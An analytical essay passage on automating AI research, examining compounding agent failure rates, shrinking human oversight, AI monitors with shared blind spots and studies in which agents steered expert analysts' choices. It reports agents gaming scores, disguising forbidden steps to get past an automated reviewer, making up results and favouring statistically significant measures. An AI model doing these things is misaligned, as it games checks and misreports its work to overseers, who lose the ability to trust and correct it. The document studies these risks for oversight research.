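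Pistillo and colleagues describe how delegating work to AI agents creates pressure to delegate the checking too. The volume and speed of AI output overwhelm human reviewers, who must then either approve work without properly checking it or pass the checking to more agents. The same report warns that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee.

Some invented numbers show how much the combination can matter. Suppose that one code change in 100 contains a serious flaw. Human reviewers catch 90% of these flaws, and engineers who know the code notice 90% of the rest before they do harm. One harmful flaw then gets through in every 10,000 changes. If an AI reviewer with some of the same blind spots as the coding agent catches only 50%, the number rises to five. If human reviewers stay but the engineers lose touch with the code and notice only 20% of what remains, it rises to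 eight. If both happen, it rises to 40, which someone who assessed only one of them would greatly underestimate.

There are signs that people's understanding is already weakening. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports concerns about the loss of skills, drawn from a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and 53 detailed interviews. By May 2026, one employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code themselves for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", though this employee also had days when everything worked. These are individual remarks, but Pistillo and colleagues also quote an industry acknowledgement that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

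Hiring fewer junior engineers could make the problem worse. Financial Express reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires. Each manager who decides not to hire a junior engineer may be right that agents can do the work. But junior engineers learn to judge code partly by writing it, so a company that hires few of them now may, in ten years, have fewer people who can review an agent's work.

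The evidence for a delegation can also depend on how closely people check the work. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. It counts a session as successful if a Claude model judges that Claude clearly did the task without needing correction. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Much of the improvement is probably real, but people also make fewer corrections when they stop looking closely. A company that relied on this measure could mistake declining oversight for better work and delegate more as a result.

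Code written and reviewed by AI could still be safe, and the AI reviewer might be better than the people it replaced. To show that it is better, the company would need evidence that doesn't rely on human steps it has already removed. One example is the share of deliberately planted flaws that the AI reviewer catches. To find conflicts in its existing arguments, the company could list beside each delegated task in its inventory the human step that is supposed to make the delegation safe. If that step is later listed as delegated, the original argument needs replacing.

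### Kahn's small decisions

In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how people can make choices that make sense one by one but add up to a result they would have rejected. In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces, he imagines a hundred consumers who each choose a small option x, and whose choices together produce the large market outcome X. If the same hundred people had voted on X, they might have rejected it. Kahn blames "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose.

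One of his cases concerns railways. Travellers decide trip by trip whether to drive, fly or take the train, and nobody asks them how to divide the money between roads, airports and railways. According to a summary of his point on Living Economics, an educational website, if some of the money that went into cars, highways and air travel had been equally available for railways, people might have chosen the train often enough to produce a different mix of transport. A traveller who usually drives but wants a train when it snows can help to close a line that they would have paid to keep.

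When a team at a company decides whether an agent should write its tests, it doesn't consider whether people should still steer the research. These decisions also change what the company can do later. If it stops reviewing code, it loses people who can review it.

Unlike Kahn's hundred choices, which are alike and simply add up, delegations interact. Handing over review changes the effect of having handed over coding, and the last human task affects the pace far more than the first. The analogy therefore understates how suddenly the situation can change. A company could make eight harmless delegations, and the ninth could then remove the human step that several of the others relied on.

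Unlike Kahn's consumers, a company has managers who can consider its small decisions together. Living Economics notes that the market offers consumers only small decisions and that only government can offer voters the large ones. A chief executive can ask at any time whether the company should delegate AI research as a whole, and can take tasks back from agents, as companies have sometimes done. Kahn observed that a business's decisions are usually larger than its customers', because each one anticipates what many customers will do. The leaders of an AI company are in the business's position, so if nobody there ever considers the combined effect of delegating these tasks, they have less excuse than a traveller who never thought about the future of the railway.

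The analogy works better for the industry as a whole. Each company chooses whether to delegate a little more, but no single company can give them all the option of stopping together. Anthropic, which is willing to pause if others verifiably do so, resembles a consumer who would vote against X but keeps choosing x. People outside the industry have even less say. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, the companies take the risks, but the public may bear the consequences.

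### Whether anyone can call the result unintended

Some companies want this outcome. OpenAI has publicly set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier AI companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. A sceptic could say that the small delegations are steps in a plan, and that Kahn's consumers are a poor comparison because they never intended the outcome of their choices.

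The objection is partly right, since it would be misleading to say that OpenAI might drift into automated research without wanting it. But deciding to pursue a goal differs from deciding that the conditions for reaching it safely are met. A company can set a date for an automated researcher years before it knows whether the agents will be trustworthy, whether their monitors will work, or whether its staff will still understand the research. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company's admission that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. Even with the goal set, somebody would have to decide later that this had changed.

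A declared goal may even make it less likely that anyone makes the later decision. Any team that wants to delegate another task can say that doing so serves the company's plan, so the proposal seems to need no further approval. The goal's date adds pressure, since a manager who insists on keeping a human step has to explain why the company might miss the deadline.

The strength of this objection depends on what the company's leaders do. If they regularly review all the delegations together, have said in advance what evidence would make them stop, and have the power to act on it, then letting the work continue is a real decision, even if no single meeting settles it. It might be a bad decision, but nobody could fairly call the result an accident. If they review only individual proposals, the objection is much weaker, because they have chosen a goal without deciding that it is safe to reach.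 The company could then have a public goal and a long list of approved delegations, but no record of anyone making what Kaplan called the biggest decision yet.

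## Testing whether the delegated tasks work as one pipeline

Agents might do well at every task on a company's list of approved delegations and still need people to carry a research project from a question to a result worth adopting. Small failure rates compound over a long project, and some of the work isn't part of any task on the list. The company has to test the tasks together to find out whether agents can complete a whole project without people.

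### How small failure rates multiply

Suppose a project takes thirty steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all thirty succeed is 0.95^30, or about 21%. An agent that rarely fails on single-task tests would therefore complete only about one project in five.

Checking the work can help a great deal. Let c be the share of failures that a check after each step catches and repairs. Then

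chance of success = (1 − 0.05 × (1 − c))^30

| Check after each step | Failures left per step | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5% | 21% |
| Catches and repairs 80% of failures | 1% | 74% |
| Shares the worker's blind spots, catches and repairs 20% | 4% | 29% |

The weak check could be a second copy of the model that did the work. A company might describe both setups as AI work with AI review, even though one completes two and a half times as many projects as the other.

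Real projects break these assumptions, so their success rate can be higher or lower than the table shows. It can be higher because failures often cluster. Suppose an agent misreads the question in 5% of projects and gets every step of those projects wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Each step then still succeeds 95% of the time, and so do 95% of projects. Many failures are also harmless, since an agent can restart a crashed job. The success rate can be lower because the table's figures are calculated as if every fault the check catches gets repaired and no repair spoils good work. If nobody fixes the faults a reviewer finds, the success rate stays at 21%.

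### The work between the tasks

The calculation also assumes that someone has divided the project into the right thirty steps. Before the first step, a researcher has to turn a broad aim into a question that an experiment can answer. Later, they have to notice when a result looks wrong even though the code ran without errors, and decide when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in similar abilities: choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

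A mistake in framing is especially hard to catch, because every later step takes the question as given. For example, a team might want a model to admit when it does not know something, and an agent might turn this into raising the share of answers that contain the words "I'm not sure". The agent could then build the dataset, train the model, run the evaluation and write the report without error. Each of the thirty tasks would get a high rating when judged separately, even though the resulting model would hedge on questions it can answer.

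An inventory can list framing as a separate task, but noticing a bad result is harder to list because it can become necessary at any point. OpenAI makes a related point in its September 2026 report on research at the company, that progress requires all the steps to go right and a failure at any of them can hold up the entire process.

### What time horizons can and cannot settle

The best-known measure of how well AI systems sustain long work is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR estimates the horizon by giving models tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which their success rate falls to the stated level. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic estimates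 that the horizon has recently been doubling roughly every four months.

Because a long task contains many steps, a time horizon already reflects some of the multiplication in the table. It can also make a model seem more reliable on long projects than it is. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of work and had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it would complete five-hour tasks about 80% of the time, a 40-hour project 18% of the time, and a 160-hour project about once in a thousand attempts. Agents that find and fix their own mistakes would do better, so the constant rate is only a rough guide.

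According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR's task suite gives only a lower bound on its time horizon, so a model with a true horizon of 20 hours could look the same as one with a horizon of 200.

Test tasks need to be messier as well as longer, because framing a question and abandoning a dead end matter little when a task comes with a clear goal and a known solution. METR has a 16-factor rubric for messiness, meaning how far a task has the complications of real work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, rates its own tasks at 7.5 on this rubric, compared with about 3.7 for the first version of METR's time-horizon suite. The paper acknowledges that even its tasks lack some of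 the complications that matter most in frontier research.

### Agents with a question and no score

A more direct test is to give agents a real research question and evaluate what they produce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in full the Princeton-led trial in which the original researchers rejected both AI-written papers. They call this kind of test a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

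One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect shifts in a table's data that may make a model's predictions from it unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had $3,000 for AI model access. Their papers were graded like conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The persona paper got a 2 and the data-shift paper got a 1.

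The engineering went much better than people had expected. Before the trial, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them, which the team fixed. People also supplied the questions and budgets, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable draft, but the agents made the research decisions themselves, with no suggestions about what to investigate.

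The projects failed at those decisions. The agent working on data shift considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no signal inside the model would work, which Viet Nguyen, the researcher who graded the paper, called "a huge leap". The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents then spent days refining papers that a good researcher would have abandoned. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit.

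In terms of the thirty-step calculation, the automated reviews caught a good share of the failures, but the agents repaired very few of them. The agents' own review never recommended accepting either of the two bad papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it a good reviewer, because one that rejected everything would have the same record. Checks worked better on definite errors. The team found five cases in which a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, and the coordinating agent caught all five before the final draft.

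To see whether the model or the software caused the first run's problems, the team repeated the data-shift project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had to stop with nearly 100 hours left. It tested its idea on real shifted data, which was better than the mostly synthetic data used in the first run, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

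Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The study also required agents to write a paper, with no option to report that they hadn't found enough for one, which may have encouraged weak negative results. Some of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they chose how to interpret the logs. These limitations do little to explain why an agent with 110 hours left would stop looking for a better approach.

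### The paper that passed review

An earlier trial looks more successful. In 2025 the company Sakana AI built AI Scientist-v2, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that three of its papers entered blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold and was then withdrawn, as agreed beforehand. Chan, Winter and colleagues call this an early proof of concept.

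Sakana's trial shows that one system can connect all the steps from idea to paper. But people still submitted and reviewed the papers, and peer review is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Submitting several papers makes a lucky acceptance likely. If each of three papers had a one in four chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 58% of the time. Sakana disclosed all three attempts, but a developer who submitted thirty papers and had one accepted might never mention the other twenty-nine.

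A workshop also accepts papers for discussion, which is a lower standard than a company should apply to a method it plans to build into its next model. Before adopting the method, the company mainly needs to know whether the finding is correct, and a reviewer with a few hours may not establish that.

### Agents with a score to improve

Agents do far better when people can define success in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and giving in to harmful requests. The project in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 extended this work.

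For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the score where the other agents could see it. The score on each of three to five benchmarks was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 40%, and failing to improve any one benchmark would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

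The agents made progress on all ten faults. The best method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is much stronger evidence than a high score alone, because an agent that had only learned the quirks of its benchmarks should have done poorly on an unseen one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. This is weak evidence about who is the better researcher, because the researchers had up to eight hours but could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study also found no detectable improvement when the agents started from a researcher's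 idea. This result is more relevant to delegation, though it applies only to human direction at the start of work on a problem that people had already defined.

People had still done most of the work that makes such a problem safe to delegate. They chose the faults, picked and validated the benchmarks, kept one hidden, ruled out methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and forbade the agents to copy answers from stronger models. These rules were needed because some agents tried to get around them. Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, an agent disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automated reviewer.

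Claude Opus 4.8 did the work, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the 2.4% may leave out tricks that the model tends to overlook. The hidden benchmark did not depend on a model to spot problems, and the operating system prevented the agents from accessing its data. The 74% in the table is more credible for a pipeline that relies on checks like this than for one that relies on a second review by the same model.

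### How good the agents' judgement has become

The judgement that researchers use from hour to hour falls between solving a problem that comes with a score and answering a completely open question. Anthropic examined this kind of judgement by comparing Claude's suggestions for the next step with the researcher's. The share of cases in which Claude's suggestion was preferred rose from 51% to 64% in five months. The way the company picked the moments biased the comparison. For a pipeline, it also matters that the comparison scores only a single suggestion and does not show where the session would have gone if someone had followed Claude's advice for ten steps in a row.

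TasteVal comes closer to that. Jaffe and Sherburn designed it to measure how well a model designs experiments and learns from them, separately from how well it codes. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results. The model then chooses its next experiment, and the process repeats for up to 40 hours of computing. The eight tasks include selecting training data. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each.

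The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert attempt needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

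One of the benchmark's side experiments tests whether two delegated tasks, experiment design and coding, fit together. Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 play both researcher and coder. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 when the roles were separate, a difference well within the noise. Combining the roles also roughly halved the spending on AI models. At least between these two tasks, a company should not count on the handover to limit what agents can do.

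Hiding the scoring rule appeared to have a larger effect. When the team did this on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see the score. The models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test dataset, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Making a measure of success is part of framing a problem, and the newer model seems to do this more sensibly.

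AI models are still weak at noticing doubtful results. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Relatedly, Chan, Winter and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

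None of the 540 submissions by models contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either. Tasks of this size may not require invention. TasteVal also does not test how models choose problems, so it cannot show whether a model that runs experiments efficiently would pick ones worth running.

OpenAI's records of real work suggest that such projects still took frequent human steering in the first half of 2026. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent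 with the definition, which includes human direction. But if a project consisted of ten such tasks, and each independently had an even chance of needing help, the project would be completed without help only about once in a thousand times.

This count of interventions includes passing remarks as well as rescues, so it probably exaggerates how much the agents depended on people. Success rates also generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output in the September report, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

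### Adding up results that are hard to check

Even if agents overcame all these weaknesses and produced hundreds of studies that looked sound, somebody would still have to decide what the studies show together. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this step could go badly wrong in safety research even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Their example is an overall safety assessment, which draws on many pieces of research to estimate how likely it is that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals.

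Bowkis and colleagues start from the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks lack them and experts can disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, which Bowkis and colleagues think are very common in safety research. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different, more capable one.

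Training agents on human approval does not solve this. When people approve wrong answers, agents learn to give those answers, and the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if their uncertainties are linked. Suppose each of ten studies has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be misleading if it were, that chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions, and the link gets harder to spot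 as the number of studies grows. Clustered failures made the thirty-step project more likely to succeed, but they are harmful here because ten studies protect a company only if they fail independently.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this, because a company that wrongly concludes its model is safe may discover the error only by deploying it.

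This argument includes no measurement of how often the errors would occur. Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch. The experts in the shadow evaluations easily saw what was wrong, but they had spent months on the same questions, which a company reviewer with a queue of agent-written reports usually has not.

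Success on tasks with clear scores addresses only part of the argument. Chen and colleagues show that agents can reduce a fault that people know how to measure, and that a hidden test can confirm the improvement. They do not show that agents can tell which faults are missing from the list, or how well ten improved scores predict a model's behaviour in use. They caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

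The two papers also agree that research on capabilities gets feedback more easily than research on safety. Researchers can test a change meant to make a model better at coding by checking whether its scores rise. A pipeline could therefore start to do capability research without people well before it could be trusted to judge whether the resulting model is safe. A company that tested the pipeline only on capability research might draw the wrong conclusion about how well it does safety research.

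### A trial that a company can run on itself

Companies can use their own finished, unpublished projects for such tests, a resource that outsiders mostly lack. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using records of completed research to measure how well agents can continue a project from some point. A company could combine this with a shadow evaluation by giving agents the question one of its teams started with, letting them work without help, and having that team grade the result.

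The agents must not be able to look up the answer. This is harder to ensure inside a company, because the original project's code and discussion may sit in the same systems the agents work in. The set should include projects that the team rightly gave up, so that an agent can succeed by stopping. It should also include both good and bad papers for the AI reviewers to assess, to test whether they can tell them apart. Whenever someone steps in, the company should record what the agent missed. If people mostly step in to fix broken software, better tools could soon make them unnecessary, but if they mostly step in to say that the question is wrong, the line of research still depends on them.

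## Checking whether human reviewers still decide

A trial on finished projects shows what agents can do alone. In everyday research, people still read the agents' plans, ask for changes and sign off on results, and a company needs to find out whether their involvement changes the course of the research.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must pick one of many projects. Some projects are so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing, so each of them has to make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate does, she does best to approve whatever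 he recommends, provided that their interests are similar enough. Say that the boss becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate, independently, with probability e. Then

share of decisions the subordinate controls = (1 − E) × e

The boss could overrule him in these cases too, but she has no reason to.

A researcher who approves an AI agent's experiment plans is in the boss's position. Suppose she receives 20 plans a week and has time to work through five, so E is 0.25, and the agent is informed about what it proposes 90% of the time. The agent then controls about 68% of the decisions. If it starts sending 40 plans a week and she still has time for only five, its share rises to 79%, even though nobody has given it new authority and she still signs every plan.

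Approving work without checking it can be sensible, and people often do it with colleagues they trust. In the model, it works because the boss and her subordinate want similar things. A company can't assume this of AI agents, because nobody yet has a reliable way to verify an agent's goals. The model also assumes that the boss knows when she is uninformed. But a researcher who has just read an agent's clear, well-argued plan may feel well informed when she has heard only the agent's side.

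### An experiment on expert judgement

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how much experts defer when the decision is formally theirs. In the study, which Anthropic published in October, 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board had set a threshold of about a 3–4% productivity gain, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

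To reach a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices that had no single right answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of the options. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. They could adjust for differences between farms at one time or compare how much farms changed over time. They also had to choose which farms to cover and how to weight the data.

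For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option, but drop that option if the evidence pointed the other way. Because the agent's preference was random, the analysts' own tastes could not explain any tendency to agree with it.

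The analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, with the lowest for which farms to cover (81%) and the highest for how to measure productivity (92%).

The baseline for the 86% is 50%, because an analyst who ignored the agent completely would still have matched it half the time. Suppose the agent settled a share s of the choices and the analysts made the rest as if it had no preference. Then

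0.86 = s + (1 − s) / 2

which gives s = 0.72. This agrees with the paper's main estimate, that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it.

A company can't use the same baseline for its own approval records, because agents' ordinary suggestions aren't random and a competent researcher will often agree with a competent agent for good reasons. If the two would have agreed on 80% of plans anyway, an approval rate of 86% would mean that the agent had settled only 30% of the decisions. To work out how many decisions the agent settled, the company has to know what its researchers would have chosen without hearing from the agent. It would also help to know how often analysts follow a human colleague who argues equally well, which the study did not measure.

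Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Few analysts seemed aware of this influence, or at least few mentioned it. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A company that asks its researchers whether they still make the decisions should therefore give little weight to a yes.

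The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that the effect on recommendations in the study's main model missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). By then the analysts could compare their own estimate with the board's threshold, but that estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. If the same holds in AI research, agents could determine most of the outcomes at a company by influencing the analysis, even if humans made every go/no-go decision.

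TecnoAndroid also objects that following a sound argument doesn't necessarily mean giving up one's judgement. This is a fair defence of the analysts, because they had two reasonable options and lost little by accepting either. But it doesn't change who made the decision, since most of them would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way. A better reason for caution is that the experimenters deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work.

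Working with the agent may also have improved the analysis. Three of the 50 analysts made serious methodological errors, compared with six of another 11 who worked without AI. But these 11 had chosen not to use AI and were less experienced on average, so the comparison is weak.

Agents in ordinary use can have preferences that nobody assigned. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had Claude agents repeat a well-known economic study of minimum wages and employment, each on its own subsample of the data. The agents chose a given way of measuring employment at least twice, and up to 12.6 times, as often when it produced the most statistically significant result. Unlike random choices, a habit like this would push every team that uses the model in the same direction, towards results that look stronger than they are.

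According to 凤凰网, the researchers suggest that the agent could present the best case for both options, or ask for the person's view before giving its own. Asking first would at least give the company the record of independent opinions it lacks, but it probably wouldn't be enough to protect those opinions, since many analysts changed their minds after stating one.

### How much of the agents' activity people read

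The analysts at least took part in the work. Safety reviewers at an AI company usually see an agent's activity only afterwards, and they see very little of it. Pistillo and colleagues estimate how little from figures that Anthropic has published. AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, which is one or two of every thousand. The total is therefore between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them:

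50 / 50 million = 0.0001%

50 / 100 million = 0.00005%

So safety reviewers read between one in two million and one in a million transcripts, and about one in 2,000 of those the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding transcripts for review. The two companies may count different things, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewers read a larger share.

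Reading only a tiny percentage of transcripts can be reasonable. Serious problems may be so rare that reading a thousand times as many transcripts at random would still miss them, so it makes sense to look where a monitor has raised an alarm. But this makes the human check depend on AI, because automated filters and AI summaries narrow down the flagged transcripts before people pick the 50. If 50 transcripts chosen at random were all harmless, a company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all transcripts were harmful. It could not draw that conclusion from 50 transcripts that AI systems helped select, however carefully people read them.

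The estimate also counts only dedicated safety review, leaving out the much larger number of researchers and engineers who read agents' work while using it. If 2,000 employees each looked through ten transcripts every working day, they would cover 100,000 a week, or 2,000 times as many as the safety reviewers. That would still be only 0.1–0.2% of the total, but it would include many of the cases in which someone cared about the result.

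Users, however, mostly check whether the agent did what they asked, so they may ignore everything else it did. They also seem to be reading less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore. It also reports that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. This is only indirect evidence about what company staff do, because reviewers can read code without commenting on it and companies may work differently from open-source projects.

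### The oversight gap

How much people read matters less than whether it is enough, and the amount needed can change too. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the shortfall the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

The paper defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. A researcher who signs a plan she doesn't understand therefore adds no oversight. The paper also distinguishes the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, meaning what it could achieve with its staff and tools, because a company may decide that using all of that capacity costs too much.

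Automation can narrow the gap. If agents write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time to check the results. Agents leave detailed logs, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which staff would not accept. AI tools may also do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people. And if agents come to make fewer mistakes than people, their work will need less checking.

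The same changes can widen it. Researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable. Automation leaves fewer people who know the code, gives them more to review, and can produce results that are hard to follow. If AI progress also speeds up, each decision about the next model may involve a larger jump in capability, so a mistake would do more harm.

A company can do much more oversight than before and still fall further behind. Suppose a team's work needs 100 hours of careful review a week and gets 80. Agents then triple the amount of work, so it needs 300 hours of review. The team increases its review time to 120 hours and uses AI tools that double how much reviewers get done in an hour. That is equivalent to 240 hours, three times as much as before, and still covers 80% of what is needed. But the shortfall has grown from 20 hours to 60. If serious flaws are as common in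 the unreviewed work as they were before, three times as many will get through.

In practice, nobody can measure these quantities so neatly in hours. But a company can test directly whether its people understand the research and catch its flaws.

### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research must explain it to independent experts, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a set of experiments or a change to how the company trains a model, and study its code, results and history before telling the team. They hold the meeting soon afterwards, so that the team doesn't have time to learn the work from scratch.

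In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. The team may use AI tools to find and display information, but must answer the questions itself. At least one person has to be able to answer questions about every important aspect. The team doesn't have to explain model behavior that nobody in the field can explain. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the contribution until the team has filled the gaps in its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its right to release anything. The auditors judge the team as a whole, and no individual should be penalized, because staff who feared a penalty would have more reason to bluff.

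The number of audits determines what they can detect. If a share f of contributions would fail and the auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. A company that passes 17 random audits can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of its contributions would fail. Auditors can improve their chances of finding a failure by targeting work that seems to have had little human attention, but they can then no longer use the results to estimate how common failures are across the company.

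A reviewer who learns quickly can pass the audit by cramming, even if they didn't understand the work when they approved it. Auditors have to look for signs of this by asking unexpected follow-up questions and checking records from the time of the approval. A reviewer who knows the work well may also fail because they explain it badly, particularly in a second language.

A more serious limitation is that people can understand a decision they didn't make. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment remembered most of their choices accurately and could give good reasons for them, though these were often the agent's reasons. Many of the analysts would probably have passed a comprehension audit. So passing an audit is only weak evidence that people steered the research, although failing one is good evidence that they have lost control of it. Auditors could learn more by asking which alternatives the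 team considered before the agent made its recommendation, and whether anyone wrote them down.

### Planting flaws for reviewers to find

A company can test its reviewers more directly by planting known flaws in the work they receive and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons or explosives to X-ray scans of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Clinical laboratories undergo similar proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends them samples whose contents it knows and checks their results.

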